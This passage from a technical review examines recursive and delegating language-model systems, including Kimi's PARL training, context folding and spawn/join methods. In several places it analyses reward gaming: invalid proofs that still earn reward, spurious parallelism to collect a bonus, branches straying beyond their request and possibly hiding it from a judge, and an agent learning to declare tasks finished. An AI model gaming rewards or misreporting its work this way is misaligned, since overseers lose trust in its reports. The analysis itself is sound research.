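where $O$ hides constant factors. With recursion, adding a fixed number of tokens to the context doubles the length of the computation a model can carry out. With one chain of thought, doubling the whole context at most roughly quadruples it.

| Way of working | What context length $S$ allows | If $S$ is polynomial in $n$ |
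|---|---|---|
| One unbroken chain of thought | At least $S$ steps, at most about $S^2$ | P |
| Summarising in a single context | Any computation that needs memory $S$ | PSPACE |
| Calls down to a fixed depth | Any computation that needs memory $S$ | PSPACE |
| Calls to any depth | Any computation of $2^{O(S)}$ steps | EXPTIME |

(P, PSPACE and EXPTIME are the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, polynomial memory and exponential time. Most researchers believe that each is strictly larger than the one before.)

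Yang, Srebro and Li also prove that more elaborate software around the calls can't solve more problems than the system in the last row, unless its tools add computing power of their own. The third row matters more for current systems, many of which allow only one level of calls. In theory, a single model that repeatedly summarises its own notes can solve everything such a system can. The system with calls may still be faster or more accurate, which the theorem doesn't address.

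### The proof, and what it costs

A Turing machine has a tape of cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and an internal state. Each step depends only on the state and the symbol under the head. A chain of thought could simulate the machine by writing down every step. The recursive simulation works out whatever it needs by making recursive calls about the previous step, without keeping a record of every step.

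To find the machine's state after step $t$, the model asks copies for the state after step $t-1$ and the symbol then under the head, then looks up the new state in the machine's rules. To find the symbol in cell $p$ after step $t$, it asks a copy where the head was after step $t-1$. If the head was on another cell, cell $p$ hasn't changed, and the model asks for its symbol one step earlier. If the head was on cell $p$, the model looks up what the machine wrote there. The model can answer any question about step 0 from the input.

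Each context holds the input, a few short answers and the numbers $t$ and $p$. The gain is exponential because each extra binary digit doubles the number of steps that a number can label, so 20 digits are enough for a million steps.

The recursion can be extremely slow because no copy keeps a record. Copies answer the same questions over and over, and the number of calls for a computation of $T$ steps can grow like $4^T$, which is more than $10^{600}$ calls for 1,000 steps. Storing answers for reuse would avoid most of this repetition, but the basic system has nowhere to store them. The theorem shows that a short context need not limit what a model can compute, but it does not give a practical method.

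The proof also shows that the existence of a decomposition means little for oversight. Each request in the proof is short and clear, and anyone could check the answer using the results returned from the previous step. But a person who read "which symbol was in cell 40 after step 900?" would learn nothing about the computation's purpose.

The condition $S(n) \geq n$ means that every call sees the whole task. The callees have little room to work, but factored cognition requires them to see only part of the task. The theorem also doesn't cover inputs longer than the context window, which the Python-based RLM is mainly used to process.

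The theorem lets the context grow with the task, but a real model's context window has a fixed size. *Computability of Agentic Systems* (Viriyasuthee, 2026) analyses systems with a fixed context in which each task can have only a limited number of subtasks. Such a system is no more powerful than a pushdown automaton, a machine that can match nested brackets but can't check that a text consists of some number of As, then the same number of Bs, then the same number of Cs. Letting the system look up its own earlier results by label restores the full power of a Turing machine.

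### Logic puzzles and small-board Go

Yang, Srebro and Li tested the idea on two kinds of search, training models to imitate records from a conventional solver. In the first, the model is given a list of conditions, for example on which of five scientists will join a project, and must determine whether any set of decisions satisfies them all. The model calls a copy of itself with the request "Alice=True". If the copy answers no, the model tries "Alice=False".

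A model with 3 billion parameters, trained on easy and medium puzzles, got 98% of easy puzzles right, 95% of medium ones and 64% of hard ones, where guessing would get 50%. GPT-4o scored 69.9%, 55.2% and 48.8%. This comparison is weak evidence about recursion, because GPT-4o had not trained on the solver's records and no model was trained on the same records in a single context.

The Go experiment includes the missing comparison. The task is to decide whether the player to move on a 4×4 board can force a win. A position is won if at least one move leaves the opponent in a lost position, and lost if every move leaves the opponent in a won position, so a proof is a tree of later positions. Three identical small networks learned the same proofs in different formats. One saw the whole proof so far, one used PENCIL, which erases finished parts of a single context, and one used calls and returns.

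| Result | Chain of thought | PENCIL | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most tokens visible at once | 16,356 | 595 | 54 |
| Whole proof reproduced, usual lengths | 73.4% | 71.0% | 91.8% |
| Whole proof reproduced, trained on short proofs and tested on long ones | 1.0% | 5.6% | 38.5% |
| Correct final answer | 96.9% | 96.5% | 99.2% |
| Correct final answer with a valid proof | 81.6% | 90.6% | 96.9% |

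The last two rows are relevant to training by outcome reward. In about 15% of positions, the chain-of-thought network reached the correct answer through an invalid proof, which would still have earned full reward if only the answer counted. The recursive network did this in about 2% of positions. However, both networks had learned by imitating valid proofs, so the result doesn't show that a recursive format would keep proofs valid when only the answer is rewarded.

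The figures for reproducing whole proofs also overstate how well all three networks perform. During scoring, the software supplied the correct text before each token, including correct returns, so no network had to continue from its own mistakes. The long proofs averaged 316 contexts, so reproducing 38.5% of them would correspond to about 99.7% success per context if failures were independent.

### Learning with part of the record hidden

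A short context might also help a model learn by hiding information it would otherwise rely on. To test this, Yang and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result, so the calls in this example return 4, 6 and 7. They trained one network on the complete record of calls and returns, and another on the same records split into separate contexts, each containing only what a callee or a waiting caller would see.

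Both networks became nearly perfect on new expressions of the same kind, although the recursive network needed fewer examples. Their performance differed on expressions deliberately excluded from the training data. In one test, the training records were at most 595 tokens long.

| Length of record, relative to the training limit | Recursive | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
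| 1 to 1.25 | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| 3 to 5 | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| Over 5 | 76.4% | 9.7% |

The recursive network did worse on the longest records partly because some individual contexts were longer than any in training. Without those contexts, it scored 85.0% in the last row. It stayed accurate when calls were nested more deeply than in training, while the other network got steadily worse.

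The chain-of-thought network may have collapsed simply because it learns a separate set of numbers for each position in the text, and the late positions of a long record never appeared in training. The recursive network restarts at the first position with every call, so it rarely had this problem.

Six further tests give better evidence because they include a misleading clue without relying on longer records. In one, the expression was add(square(square(Z)), Y), where Z is a long calculation with result $z$. In training, Yang and colleagues chose Y so that the final answer always equalled $z$. If $z$ is 3, squaring twice gives 81, which becomes 1, so they set Y to 2 to make the answer 3. A network that sees the whole record can copy the earlier 3 instead of adding, but the recursive caller sees only the 1 and the 2 and has to add them.

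When the test used other values of Y, the chain-of-thought network got 7.0% right and gave the copied number 92.7% of the time. The recursive network got 87.3% right. Across all six tests, the chain-of-thought network scored between 0.3% and 14.7%, and the recursive network scored between 86.0% and 99.7%. The researchers deliberately hid every clue from the recursive network, so these tests show what isolation can prevent. They don't measure how often such clues occur in ordinary training data.

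### Why a narrower view can help

Yang and colleagues explain the results through an observation function $\Pi$, which maps the complete record $x$ to the part the network can see. For chain of thought, $\Pi(x) = x$. For the recursive model, $\Pi(x)$ is the current context, and its prediction has the form

$$f(x) = g(\Pi(x))$$

The network must therefore make the same prediction for any two records with the same visible part. If it handles a context correctly in training, it will do so inside any larger task and at any depth. Cai and colleagues' proof for recursive addition used the same idea, but they could test every context a call could receive. Here the guarantee covers only contexts that occurred in training.

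On familiar kinds of task, a wider view costs little. Consider an idealised learner that picks the shortest rule consistent with $m$ examples. If the correct rule takes $k$ bits to describe, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the learner's error rate is at most

$$\frac{k \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{m}$$

A chain-of-thought network can imitate a recursive one by identifying the current context and ignoring everything else. This lengthens the rule the network must learn by at most a constant factor plus a fixed amount, so it needs only modestly more examples.

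The preference for short rules can hurt out-of-domain performance, because "copy that number" may be shorter than the correct rule and fit the training data equally well. Yang and colleagues prove that if the chosen rule is shorter than every rule that fits the data using only the visible context, the chosen rule must fail on some subproblem from training when that subproblem appears alone. The proof applies to the idealised learner, and real networks only roughly prefer short rules.

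Calls may not be the only way to get this benefit. In *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used PENCIL's erasing method to train a small transformer on random programs, and it then ran human-written programs for multiplication and logic puzzles. Yang and colleagues compared recursion only with a network given the full context, so their results don't separate the effect of calls from that of erasing.

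### Correct returns, sufficient requests and a known decomposition

The expressiveness theorem assumes that every callee answers correctly, but even rare errors add up over many calls. In the search of 2,097,151 nodes, independent errors at a rate of one in a million would leave a 12% chance of no errors. Not every error would change the final answer, but a caller has no way to identify the ones that do. In Wang's tests with two levels of calls, one model asked to find a string hidden in a text instead returned the "magic numbers" of nuclear physics, which it had learned in training.

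Deleting a callee's working gives some protection against errors that lead to more errors. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches how errors that stay in context could make later errors more likely, so that a failure rate $\bar{q}$ grows to about $\bar{q}(1+c)^{t-1}$ by step $t$, where $c$ is the strength of the effect. The paper doesn't fit this formula to data. When a callee returns only its answer, the caller doesn't see the faulty working, but a wrong answer stays in the caller's context.

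Requests must also contain everything the callee needs. "square(3)" is complete on its own, but "Alice=True" can't be understood without the puzzle, so in the puzzle experiment the software put the original puzzle into every context. This works only if the task is short enough to fit in every context.

The training data also supplied the decomposition. A solver chose every call in the logic and Go records, and the function definitions determined every call in the expressions. None of these experiments used reinforcement learning. They show that recursive models can compute a great deal and can learn a good decomposition from examples, but they don't show whether training with a reward would lead a model to a decomposition that people can read.

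Training by reward could also weaken the protection against misleading clues. In the expression experiments, fixed rules determined what each callee saw. A caller trained by reward writes its own requests, and it can learn to include a clue, such as a guess at the final answer, if doing so raises the score in training. The callee would then see the clue even though it still sees only its request.

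## Training only the model that delegates

In *Kimi K2.5*, the Kimi Team (2026) at Moonshot AI trained a caller with reinforcement learning on much larger tasks than logic puzzles or small-board Go. In their method, Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning (PARL), the caller learns when to start callees and what to ask them, while the callees' weights stay fixed.

### Frozen callees

The callees run on saved intermediate versions of the model, which stay fixed while the caller keeps learning, so the caller and callees are no longer exact copies. To save computation, the Kimi Team first trained the caller with smaller callees and later switched to larger ones.

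Training treats what each callee returns as part of the environment, like a web page from a search, so only the tokens that the caller wrote contribute to the policy gradient. The Kimi Team also leaves out any token whose probability has changed too much since the model produced the attempt.

The first reason for freezing the callees is to avoid credit-assignment errors. In the spell-counting example, a shared reward penalised the six correct callees in attempt 3 and reinforced the two mistakes that cancelled out in attempt 4.

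The caller still gets some undeserved blame, since its sensible split in attempt 3 earns the same −1. But a frozen callee makes mistakes on a given request at the same rate throughout training, so these errors average out over many attempts. Training only the caller also leaves far fewer decisions to evaluate. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* describes a later version in which the caller oversees 15 steps while callees carry out up to 4,000.

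The second reason is that frozen callees don't change during training, except when the developers switch to larger ones. If they did, a request that worked last week might fail this week, and the caller would be learning from outdated results. HIRO, the robot system with target positions, had to replace its old goals for this reason. Frozen callees also can't learn a private shorthand from the caller, which may help requests keep their plain meaning.

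The disadvantage is that the callees never get better at the work they receive, so the caller has to learn to work around their weaknesses. The main text of the Kimi Team's report includes no comparison with a run that also trained the callees, so the case for freezing them rests on these arguments and on the success of the whole system.

### Two temporary rewards

For a task $x$ and an attempt $y$, the caller's reward has three terms:

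$$r_{\text{PARL}}(x,y) = \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}(x,y)$$

The first term rewards the caller for starting callees, the second rewards it when the callees complete their subtasks, and the last, $r_{\text{perf}}$, scores the result of the whole task. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ determine how much the first two terms count.

The first term is meant to prevent serial collapse, in which the caller settles into doing everything itself. Suppose, for illustration, that early in training the model solves 50% of tasks alone but only 30% when it delegates, because it doesn't yet write good requests. Attempts with callees will then tend to get negative advantages, and the model will delegate less and less. Once no attempt in a group contains a call, the model can't discover that with practice it would have solved 70% by delegating. A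 bonus of 0.3 for delegating changes this, because attempts with callees now get an average reward of 0.6, compared with 0.5 for attempts without them. Moonshot AI's help page *Agent Swarm* also uses "serial collapse" for handing the whole task to a single callee.

The bonus creates a new problem, which the Kimi Team calls spurious parallelism. The caller can collect the bonus by starting many callees without dividing the task usefully. The second term is meant to discourage this by rewarding only finished subtasks. It should work well against subtasks that are impossible or too vague to finish, but it seems weaker against trivial ones, since a callee told to return the word "done" will always finish.

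The Kimi Team lowers both weights to zero over the course of training, so that by the end only the result is rewarded. A permanent bonus of 0.3 would train the model to delegate with a 60% success rate, for an average reward of 0.9, rather than work alone with an 85% success rate, for an average of 0.85. After the weights reach zero, starting a pointless callee no longer adds to the caller's reward, but it may not reduce it either, so the habit could survive.

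### Counting critical steps

The Kimi Team limits the length of an attempt by its critical steps, which measure how long the attempt takes when callees work at the same time. An attempt consists of stages. In each stage $t$, the caller either uses a tool itself or starts a group of callees, and the stage lasts until the slowest callee finishes:

$$\text{CriticalSteps} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(S^{(t)}_{\text{main}} + \max_i S^{(t)}_{\text{sub},i}\right)$$

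$S^{(t)}_{\text{main}}$ is the number of steps the caller takes, usually one, and $S^{(t)}_{\text{sub},i}$ is the number that callee $i$ takes. Suppose a caller has to build a table of companies and their founders:

| Stage | Caller's steps | Callees' steps | Critical steps | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for a list of companies | 1 | none | 1 | 1 |
| Start three callees to find founders | 1 | 12, 8 and 10 | 13 | 31 |
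| Start two callees to check doubtful names | 1 | 5 and 6 | 7 | 12 |
| Save the table | 1 | none | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 41 | 22 | 45 |

If the caller divided the first search more evenly, so that each callee took ten steps, the number of critical steps would fall from 22 to 20. Splitting only the eight-step search in two would save no critical steps, because the caller would still wait for the twelve-step one. Adding five callees that each took one step alongside the first group would raise the total number of steps to 50 but leave the critical steps at 22. The measure therefore favours balanced divisions of work, but it doesn't penalise useless callees that finish quickly.

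This limit gives the caller a reason to use callees in parallel even after the bonus is gone. The Kimi Team added another reason by writing training tasks that are hard to complete one step at a time within the limits, such as searching many independent sources, analysing long documents and downloading large numbers of files. The tasks don't tell the model to use callees. Accuracy and the amount of parallel work rose together during training, but the increase in parallel work isn't surprising, because the bonus, the step limit and the tasks all favoured it. These choices partly determined when the caller delegates, and it may delegate too readily on ordinary tasks.

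### What the swarm gained

Moonshot calls the resulting system Agent Swarm. The Kimi Team compared it with the same model working alone on two public tests and one in-house test. BrowseComp consists of questions that take many steps of web research to answer. WideSearch requires collecting large sets of facts, and wrong and missing items both lower the score, as they do on OOLONG-Pairs.

| Test | Alone | Alone, with context management | Swarm |
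|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6% | 74.9% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch | 72.7% | not reported | 79.0% |
| Moonshot's own swarm test | 41.6% | not reported | 58.3% |

On BrowseComp, the swarm scores 17.8 points higher than the lone model. However, the lone model gains 14.3 points just by discarding its accumulated history when its context window fills up, which leaves the swarm only 3.5 points ahead. Most of the swarm's advantage on this test may therefore come from avoiding an overfull context, which discarding history also does. The swarm's largest gain over a lone model with context management could be on Moonshot's own test, but the Kimi Team doesn't report that comparison, and it designed the test's tasks to reward parallel work.

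The swarm also saved time on WideSearch, where the Kimi Team measured how long each system took to reach a given score. The lone model took about three times as long as the swarm to reach 30%, and about 4.5 times as long to reach 70%. The lone model needed roughly four times as long for 70% as for 30%, while the swarm reached 70% sooner than the lone model reached 30%. The widely quoted figure of 4.5 is the largest saving on one test that suits parallel work, but Moonshot claims on its help page that the swarm finishes tasks in general about 4.5 times faster.

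A swarm can finish a task faster than a lone model and still cost more. A limit on critical steps allows a swarm of 100 callees to take many times as many steps as a lone model, and according to the help page, swarm tasks use significantly more credits than standard ones. The comparisons don't hold total computation equal, so some of the gain in accuracy may come from doing more work.

Readers also can't tell how much of the gain comes from training, because the main text doesn't report how the model performed with the same callees before PARL. Any capable model might achieve some of the gain with 100 helpers. The main text also doesn't give the values of $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, the schedule for reducing them, an exact formula for $r_{\text{parallel}}$, or results with either extra term removed. The explanation of what each term prevents is plausible, and the Kimi Team presumably saw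 both failures, but readers can't tell how often they occurred or how well the terms prevented them.

### From K2.5 to K3

In April 2026 Moonshot released K2.6, which raised the maximum from 100 callees and 1,500 steps to 300 callees and 4,000 steps. According to Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K2.6*, the model scored 83.2% on BrowseComp when working alone with context management and 86.3% as a swarm. The 3.1-point difference is about the same as for K2.5, despite the larger swarm. On WideSearch, K2.6 scored 80.8% alone, more than K2.5 had scored as a swarm. The post doesn't explain how Moonshot trained the new caller. It introduces a preview feature that lets the caller assign work to people and to agents running other models, so the caller may send requests to workers it never trained with.

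K3 followed in July 2026 with a context window of a million tokens. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), reports that K3 scored 90.4% on BrowseComp working alone without any context management, which is higher than K2.6 scored with its swarm. K3 is a much larger model, so a swarm might still help it, but the longer window removes one reason to delegate on this test. The post also mentions an analysis of 391 gravitational-wave events by more than 20 callees at once, but doesn't compare it to K3 working alone.

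Little is public about how Moonshot trained K3 to delegate. The abstract of the technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), describes reinforcement learning on general, agentic and coding tasks but doesn't mention the swarm. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, an essay about the full report, adds that Moonshot trained nine teacher models, one for each combination of these three areas and three levels of reasoning effort, then combined them into a single model. It doesn't mention the swarm either. Moonshot's help page says K3 now runs the swarm and still names PARL as the training method, but gives no details specific to K3.

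### Changing one decision and running the plan again

PARL reduces the number of decisions that share a reward, but the caller's remaining decisions still share one. *COLLATOR* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also trains only the caller, but estimates the value of some of its decisions separately. The caller writes a complete plan before any worker starts. For each worker, the plan specifies a duty, a capacity level (which determines the model that does the work) and the other workers whose results that worker will receive. The workers needn't be copies of the caller. They all see the original task as well, so they aren't isolated as they would be in factored cognition.

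The reward for a plan includes a bonus for using few tokens and penalties for each worker, each link between workers and the plan's depth. Chen and colleagues penalize the use of workers permanently, whereas Moonshot temporarily rewarded its caller for using callees.

To evaluate a single decision, they make one change to the plan $y$. They delete a link, replace a specific duty with a generic one, or assign a cheaper model. They then run the changed plan $\tilde{y}$ and compare the rewards:

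$$\Delta R = R(x, y) - R(x, \tilde{y})$$

Suppose that a plan for counting spells earns 1.2, and that it earns 0.1 without the link that passes one reader's list to the worker who adds up the totals. Then $\Delta R = 1.1$, and the link was worth keeping. Training makes the better version of the changed words more likely relative to the worse one, by minimising

$$-\,w \log \sigma\left(\beta\,\operatorname{sign}(\Delta R)\,\left[s(y) - s(\tilde{y})\right]\right)$$

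where $s$ is the average log-probability of the changed words in each plan, $\sigma$ is the function $1/(1+e^{-u})$, and $\beta$ controls how sharply the training distinguishes the two. The weight $w$ grows with the size of $\Delta R$ up to a limit, and the method ignores very small differences. The rest of the plan gets no credit from this comparison, although an ordinary GRPO reward still applies to the plan as a whole.

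Zhang described the difficulty that ordinary attempts rarely show what would have happened after a different choice. Chen and colleagues address this by creating the alternative on purpose. But their three kinds of change only simplify a plan, so the comparison can't reveal a useful link that the caller left out. None of the changes removes a worker, so whether to start one still depends on the shared reward. If workers give different answers each time they run, a single comparison may also reflect luck.

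| Training | MMLU | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 72.9% | 81.7% | 79.5% |
| Imitation and GRPO | 83.1% | 93.4% | 85.4% |
| Imitation, GRPO and single changes | 84.3% | 94.3% | 86.2% |

(MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, and the other two tests consist of mathematical word problems.)

Most of the improvement came from the shared reward. The comparisons added about one point on each test, which on MMLU is 19 of 1,531 questions. They had a clearer effect on token use, which fell by 10% to 32% when weighted by the workers' capacity. They also require extra runs during training, though Chen and colleagues save some of that work by reusing the results of workers that the change doesn't affect.

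These problems are short enough for one model to solve alone, so the results provide little evidence about searches with hundreds of callees. The method would also be harder to apply there. Moonshot's caller chooses its next requests after reading earlier returns, so changing one request could change every later decision. A rerun would then measure the combined effect of the changed request and any changes in later decisions, and it could take thousands of steps.

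## Training caller and callee together at one level of delegation

Moonshot's callees do not improve at the work they receive because their weights are frozen. If caller and callee share weights, training can improve both, but one reward then has to cover the caller's requests, the callees' work and the results they return. In 2025, researchers at ByteDance, UC Berkeley and Microsoft each trained models this way, with callees that made no calls of their own.

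### Opening and folding a branch

An agent that searches the web usually keeps every page it has read in one context, which fills up. *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gave the agent two commands to prevent this. The `branch` command opens a subtask with a written request, and `return` closes it with a message. The software then deletes everything the agent did in between from the main context and keeps only the message.

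Suppose an agent has to identify a musician from clues about an album, an award and an interview. It uses 3,000 tokens to list the clues, then opens a branch to find artists who fit the album clue. In the branch, it reads 20,000 tokens of web pages and returns a 200-token list of candidates. The main context now holds about 3,200 tokens, and the next branch, on the award, starts from that context.

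If $\tau_{<i}$ is everything that has happened before step $i$, the model chooses its next action $a_i$ from

$$a_i \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q, \mathcal{F}(\tau_{<i}))$$

where $q$ is the question and $\mathcal{F}$ removes the inside of every closed branch. Branches run one after another. With a limit of 32,768 tokens on the context and ten branches per task, the agent can process up to 327,680 tokens in total. A branch can't open further branches, because Sun and colleagues wanted to keep the structure simple.

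### Three penalties

Rewarding only correct answers left two bad habits in place. The agent read long documents in the main context until it ran out of room, or it finished a subtask and carried on with the rest of the task inside the same branch. FoldGRPO, Sun and colleagues' version of GRPO, therefore adds a penalty $Q_{i,t}$ for individual tokens. The advantage of token $t$ in attempt $i$ is

$$A_{i,t} = \frac{\max(0,\; R_i + Q_{i,t}) - m}{s}$$

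where $R_i$ is 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise, and $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of these rewards across the group.

| Penalty | Tokens it applies to | $Q$ |
|---|---|---|
| Unfolded tokens | The whole main thread once it fills more than half the context limit, except turns that open a branch | −1 |
| Out of scope | A whole branch that did work outside its request | −0.2 |
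| Failed tool call | The turn that made the call | −1 |

Because the sum of reward and penalty can't fall below 0, a penalty can cancel the reward for a success but can't make a failure worse. If half the attempts in a group succeed, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. Tokens in a successful attempt then normally get an advantage of +1, but those in an out-of-scope branch get +0.6 and those with a penalty of −1 get −1. In a failed attempt, every token gets −1 whatever its penalty. Training therefore reinforces an out-of-scope branch that led to a right answer, though less than one that kept to its request. The out-of-scope branch's advantage turns negative only when more than 80% of the group succeeds.

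A small model, GPT-5-nano, judges whether a branch stayed in scope by comparing its request with its return. Like AlphaNPI's post-conditions, this ties the callee's reward to the request it received, but a model's judgment replaces a hand-written test. The judge could miss a branch that strayed without reporting it. The penalty applies only to the branch, so the caller can write a vague request such as "find the answer", for which almost any work is in scope, without being penalized.

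### What training changed

Sun and colleagues trained Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance with 36 billion parameters, on 680 questions from BrowseComp-Plus and tested it on another 150. They trained it separately on software bugs and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs.

| Agent | Context limit | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, untrained | 327,680 | 47.8% | 55.2% |
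| Single agent, GRPO | 327,680 | 54.0% | 57.4% |
| Agent that summarises when full, GRPO | 32,768 | 52.7% | 55.0% |
| Folding, untrained | 32,768 | 42.0% | 49.2% |
| Folding, GRPO | 32,768 | 56.7% | 56.4% |
| Folding, FoldGRPO | 32,768 | 62.0% | 58.0% |

On BrowseComp-Plus, the folding agent trained with penalties answered 12 more questions correctly than a trained single agent with ten times the context. When trained with ordinary GRPO, it was 4 questions ahead, which could easily be chance. Most of the advantage therefore depends on the penalties, and the single agent was trained without any extra rewards.

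The difference on SWE-bench Verified is three tasks out of 500. The benchmark is also weak evidence. An audit OpenAI released in February 2026 found that models had seen some of the tasks in training, and that many of the tasks they often failed had tests that reject correct solutions.

The penalties had a clearer effect on how the agent worked. These figures are for BrowseComp-Plus:

| Behaviour | Untrained | GRPO | FoldGRPO |
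|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks finished within the context limit | 80.6% | 73.8% | 93.5% |
| Length of the main context, in tokens | 12,195 | 22,285 | 7,752 |
| Branches that stayed in scope | 77.4% | 76.2% | 89.5% |
| Branches per task | 3.5 | 3.9 | 5.0 |

Ordinary GRPO raised accuracy by 14.7 points while the share of branches that stayed in scope fell slightly. On the software tasks, it raised accuracy by 7.2 points while the share in scope fell from 47.3% to 41.9%. FoldGRPO raised that share to 75.4%. An outcome reward can therefore improve a model's answers while its callees become slightly less likely to stay within what it asked them to do. The judge used in training probably also produced these scope figures, so part of the rise under FoldGRPO may come from branches learning to satisfy that judge.

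Given 50 questions in one session, the trained agent opened 32.6 branches on average, although no training task had allowed more than ten. Another version, which could run several branches at once, read 110 pages per task instead of 80 but scored about the same, 61.3%. The conference version of the work, *Scaling Long-Horizon Agent via Context Folding*, calls the training method FoldPO.

### Folding with smaller models

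The gains were much smaller in *TreeFlex* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which trained a folding agent from a model with 4 billion parameters. The test used the same 150 questions, with eight attempts at each. The folding agent scored 42.8%, compared with 41.5% for a single agent with the same context limit and 42.7% for one with a limit of 254,000 tokens. Before training, the folding agent scored 33.1% and the single agent 36.2%, so training helped folding more, as it had for Sun and colleagues.

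These researchers compared folding with their own system, TreeFlex, which lets the model return to any saved point in its search. TreeFlex reached 48.8% but generated nearly three times as many tokens as the folding agent. They trained each system only once.

On software tasks, a different model with 9 billion parameters opened a branch to delegate work in only 2 of 1,500 attempts when given the prompt that Sun and colleagues had released. A new prompt called for a series of small branches, each returning one checkable result, such as a single edit or test run. This prompt raised the score from 31.7% to 49.5% without any training, while reinforcement learning with the original prompt reached only 43.3%.

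Reinforcement learning with the new prompt lowered the score to 45.2%. During training, a correct repair earned a reward only if the agent also declared the task finished, but the final test accepted correct repairs either way. The agent learned to declare tasks finished more often, and it made far fewer correct repairs in attempts where it made no such declaration. Here, asking for smaller pieces that were easier to check improved performance more than training did.

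TreeFlex also penalizes out-of-scope work. Its judge also sees a brief record of each search and page read, which makes it harder for the model to hide such work by leaving it out of the return. The penalty applies only to the turn in which the model strayed.

Folding creates another problem for credit assignment. *ECHO* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that after a fold, the training method can't identify which earlier searches supported the answer, so a success also rewards useless ones. ECHO's agent keeps a short, numbered note on each step. When its context fills up, it chooses which notes to keep, and success rewards the steps those notes describe. This agent scored 43.4% on BrowseComp-Plus, against 36.1% for one with a rolling summary. The paper focuses on that comparison rather than on one with FoldGRPO.

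### When learned summaries change what the model sees

A folding agent uses the same weights to write a return and later to read it. When training changes those weights, the returns change too, so the caller makes its next decision from different text. *FoldAct* (Shao, Miao and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem in agents that summarise their own history. If a new version of the model leaves an important fact out of its summaries, later actions get worse. The model is then trained on those worse attempts, and its summaries may deteriorate further.

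Shao and colleagues argue that replacing old text with a summary violates a basic assumption of reinforcement learning, but this claim seems too strong. What an agent sees always depends on its policy, since different search queries return different pages. Policy gradients require only that the same action in the same situation has the same range of effects, and summarization meets this requirement. Learned summaries can still make training unstable in practice.

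Their main remedy is a consistency loss. Let $s_t$ be the shortened context at step $t$ and $h_{0:t}$ the full history, which the software keeps for training. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{consistency}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \text{KL}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_{0:t})\right)\right]$$

KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they are identical. The loss therefore trains the model to act on the shortened context as it would on the full history.

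FoldAct also computes separate losses for summaries and for other actions. With a single loss, summaries that make up 10% of the tokens would contribute only about 10% of the training signal, even though a bad summary can ruin every later step. A summary receives a reward of 0.2 if the agent uses it and the task succeeds, and a penalty of 0.2 if the agent writes it before finding any information.

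Shao and colleagues tested FoldAct on a model with 7 billion parameters. Without the consistency loss, the model began writing long, repetitive text after about 50 training steps, and training collapsed at step 173. With the loss, training stayed stable. Scores on questions that combine several documents rose from 34.9 to 38.5, but on a second set they fell slightly, from 33.3 to 32.9. Computing the loss requires the model to process the full history as well, which raised the time per training step from 98 to 934 seconds. To save time, FoldAct trains on a random half of the steps in each attempt.

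Nobody has shown that the same loss works for returns from a callee. In principle, a trainer could compare what the caller does after reading the return with what it would do after reading all of the callee's work. That might favour returns that include everything relevant to the caller's next decision.

### Spawn and join

Sun and colleagues' main system runs one branch at a time. Pan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Adaptive Parallel Reasoning with Language Models*, had already trained a model whose callees work at the same time. Their task was Countdown, in which the model must combine four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, it can make 10 from 1, 4, 6 and 8 as (8 − 6) × (4 + 1).

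The caller starts its callees with `spawn`, which takes a list of messages, one for each callee. A callee sees only its own message, such as a partial calculation and the numbers still unused. It ends with `join`, which returns the callee's solution, or nothing if it found none. The caller continues once every callee has finished. *ThreadWeaver* (2025), which describes a later system of the same kind, states the rule that callees cannot read one another's work before they join.

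For the same request, local checking can take seconds if the callee returns a solution but be much harder if it returns nothing, since a person would have to repeat the whole search to know that the callee hadn't missed anything.

Pan and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on 500,000 search records from a conventional solver, which decided at random when to split the search. They then trained caller and callees together with GRPO, rewarding only correct solutions. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 83.4%. A model trained to write out its whole search in one context improved from 57.3% to 60.0%.

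Most of the improvement from reinforcement learning came from using more callees. The average rose from 6.1 to 8.2 callees per problem, and total tokens rose by about half. When Pan and colleagues made the model use ten callees, its accuracy was 83.2% before this training and 83.3% after. The model had learned to search more, but not to divide the search better or choose more promising calculations.

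Running callees in parallel also saved time. At about five seconds per problem, the delegating model solved 75.2% and the single search 57.3%, both before reinforcement learning. However, the delegating model had seven extra processors for its callees. With equal totals of about 20,000 tokens, it solved 80.1%, compared with 66.6% for a majority vote over seven single searches. Below about 4,000 tokens, it did worse than a single search because it used some of its tokens to manage callees.

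### Fork and join

A caller that waits for its callees can't work in the meantime. In *The Era of Agentic Organization*, Chi, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a model, AsyncThink, that keeps working after it makes a call. The caller uses a fork command to send a request to a callee and a join command to get the return. It waits only if it reaches the join before the callee has finished. In one number puzzle, the caller asked a callee to look for solutions that use multiplication, and meanwhile looked for others itself.

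Chi and colleagues measured speed by critical-path latency, which works like the Kimi Team's critical steps but counts tokens. For example, a caller might write 100 tokens, fork, write 200 more and then need the return from a callee that takes 400 tokens. The return is ready after 500 tokens. If the caller then writes another 100 tokens, the latency is 600 tokens, although the two instances wrote 800 in total.

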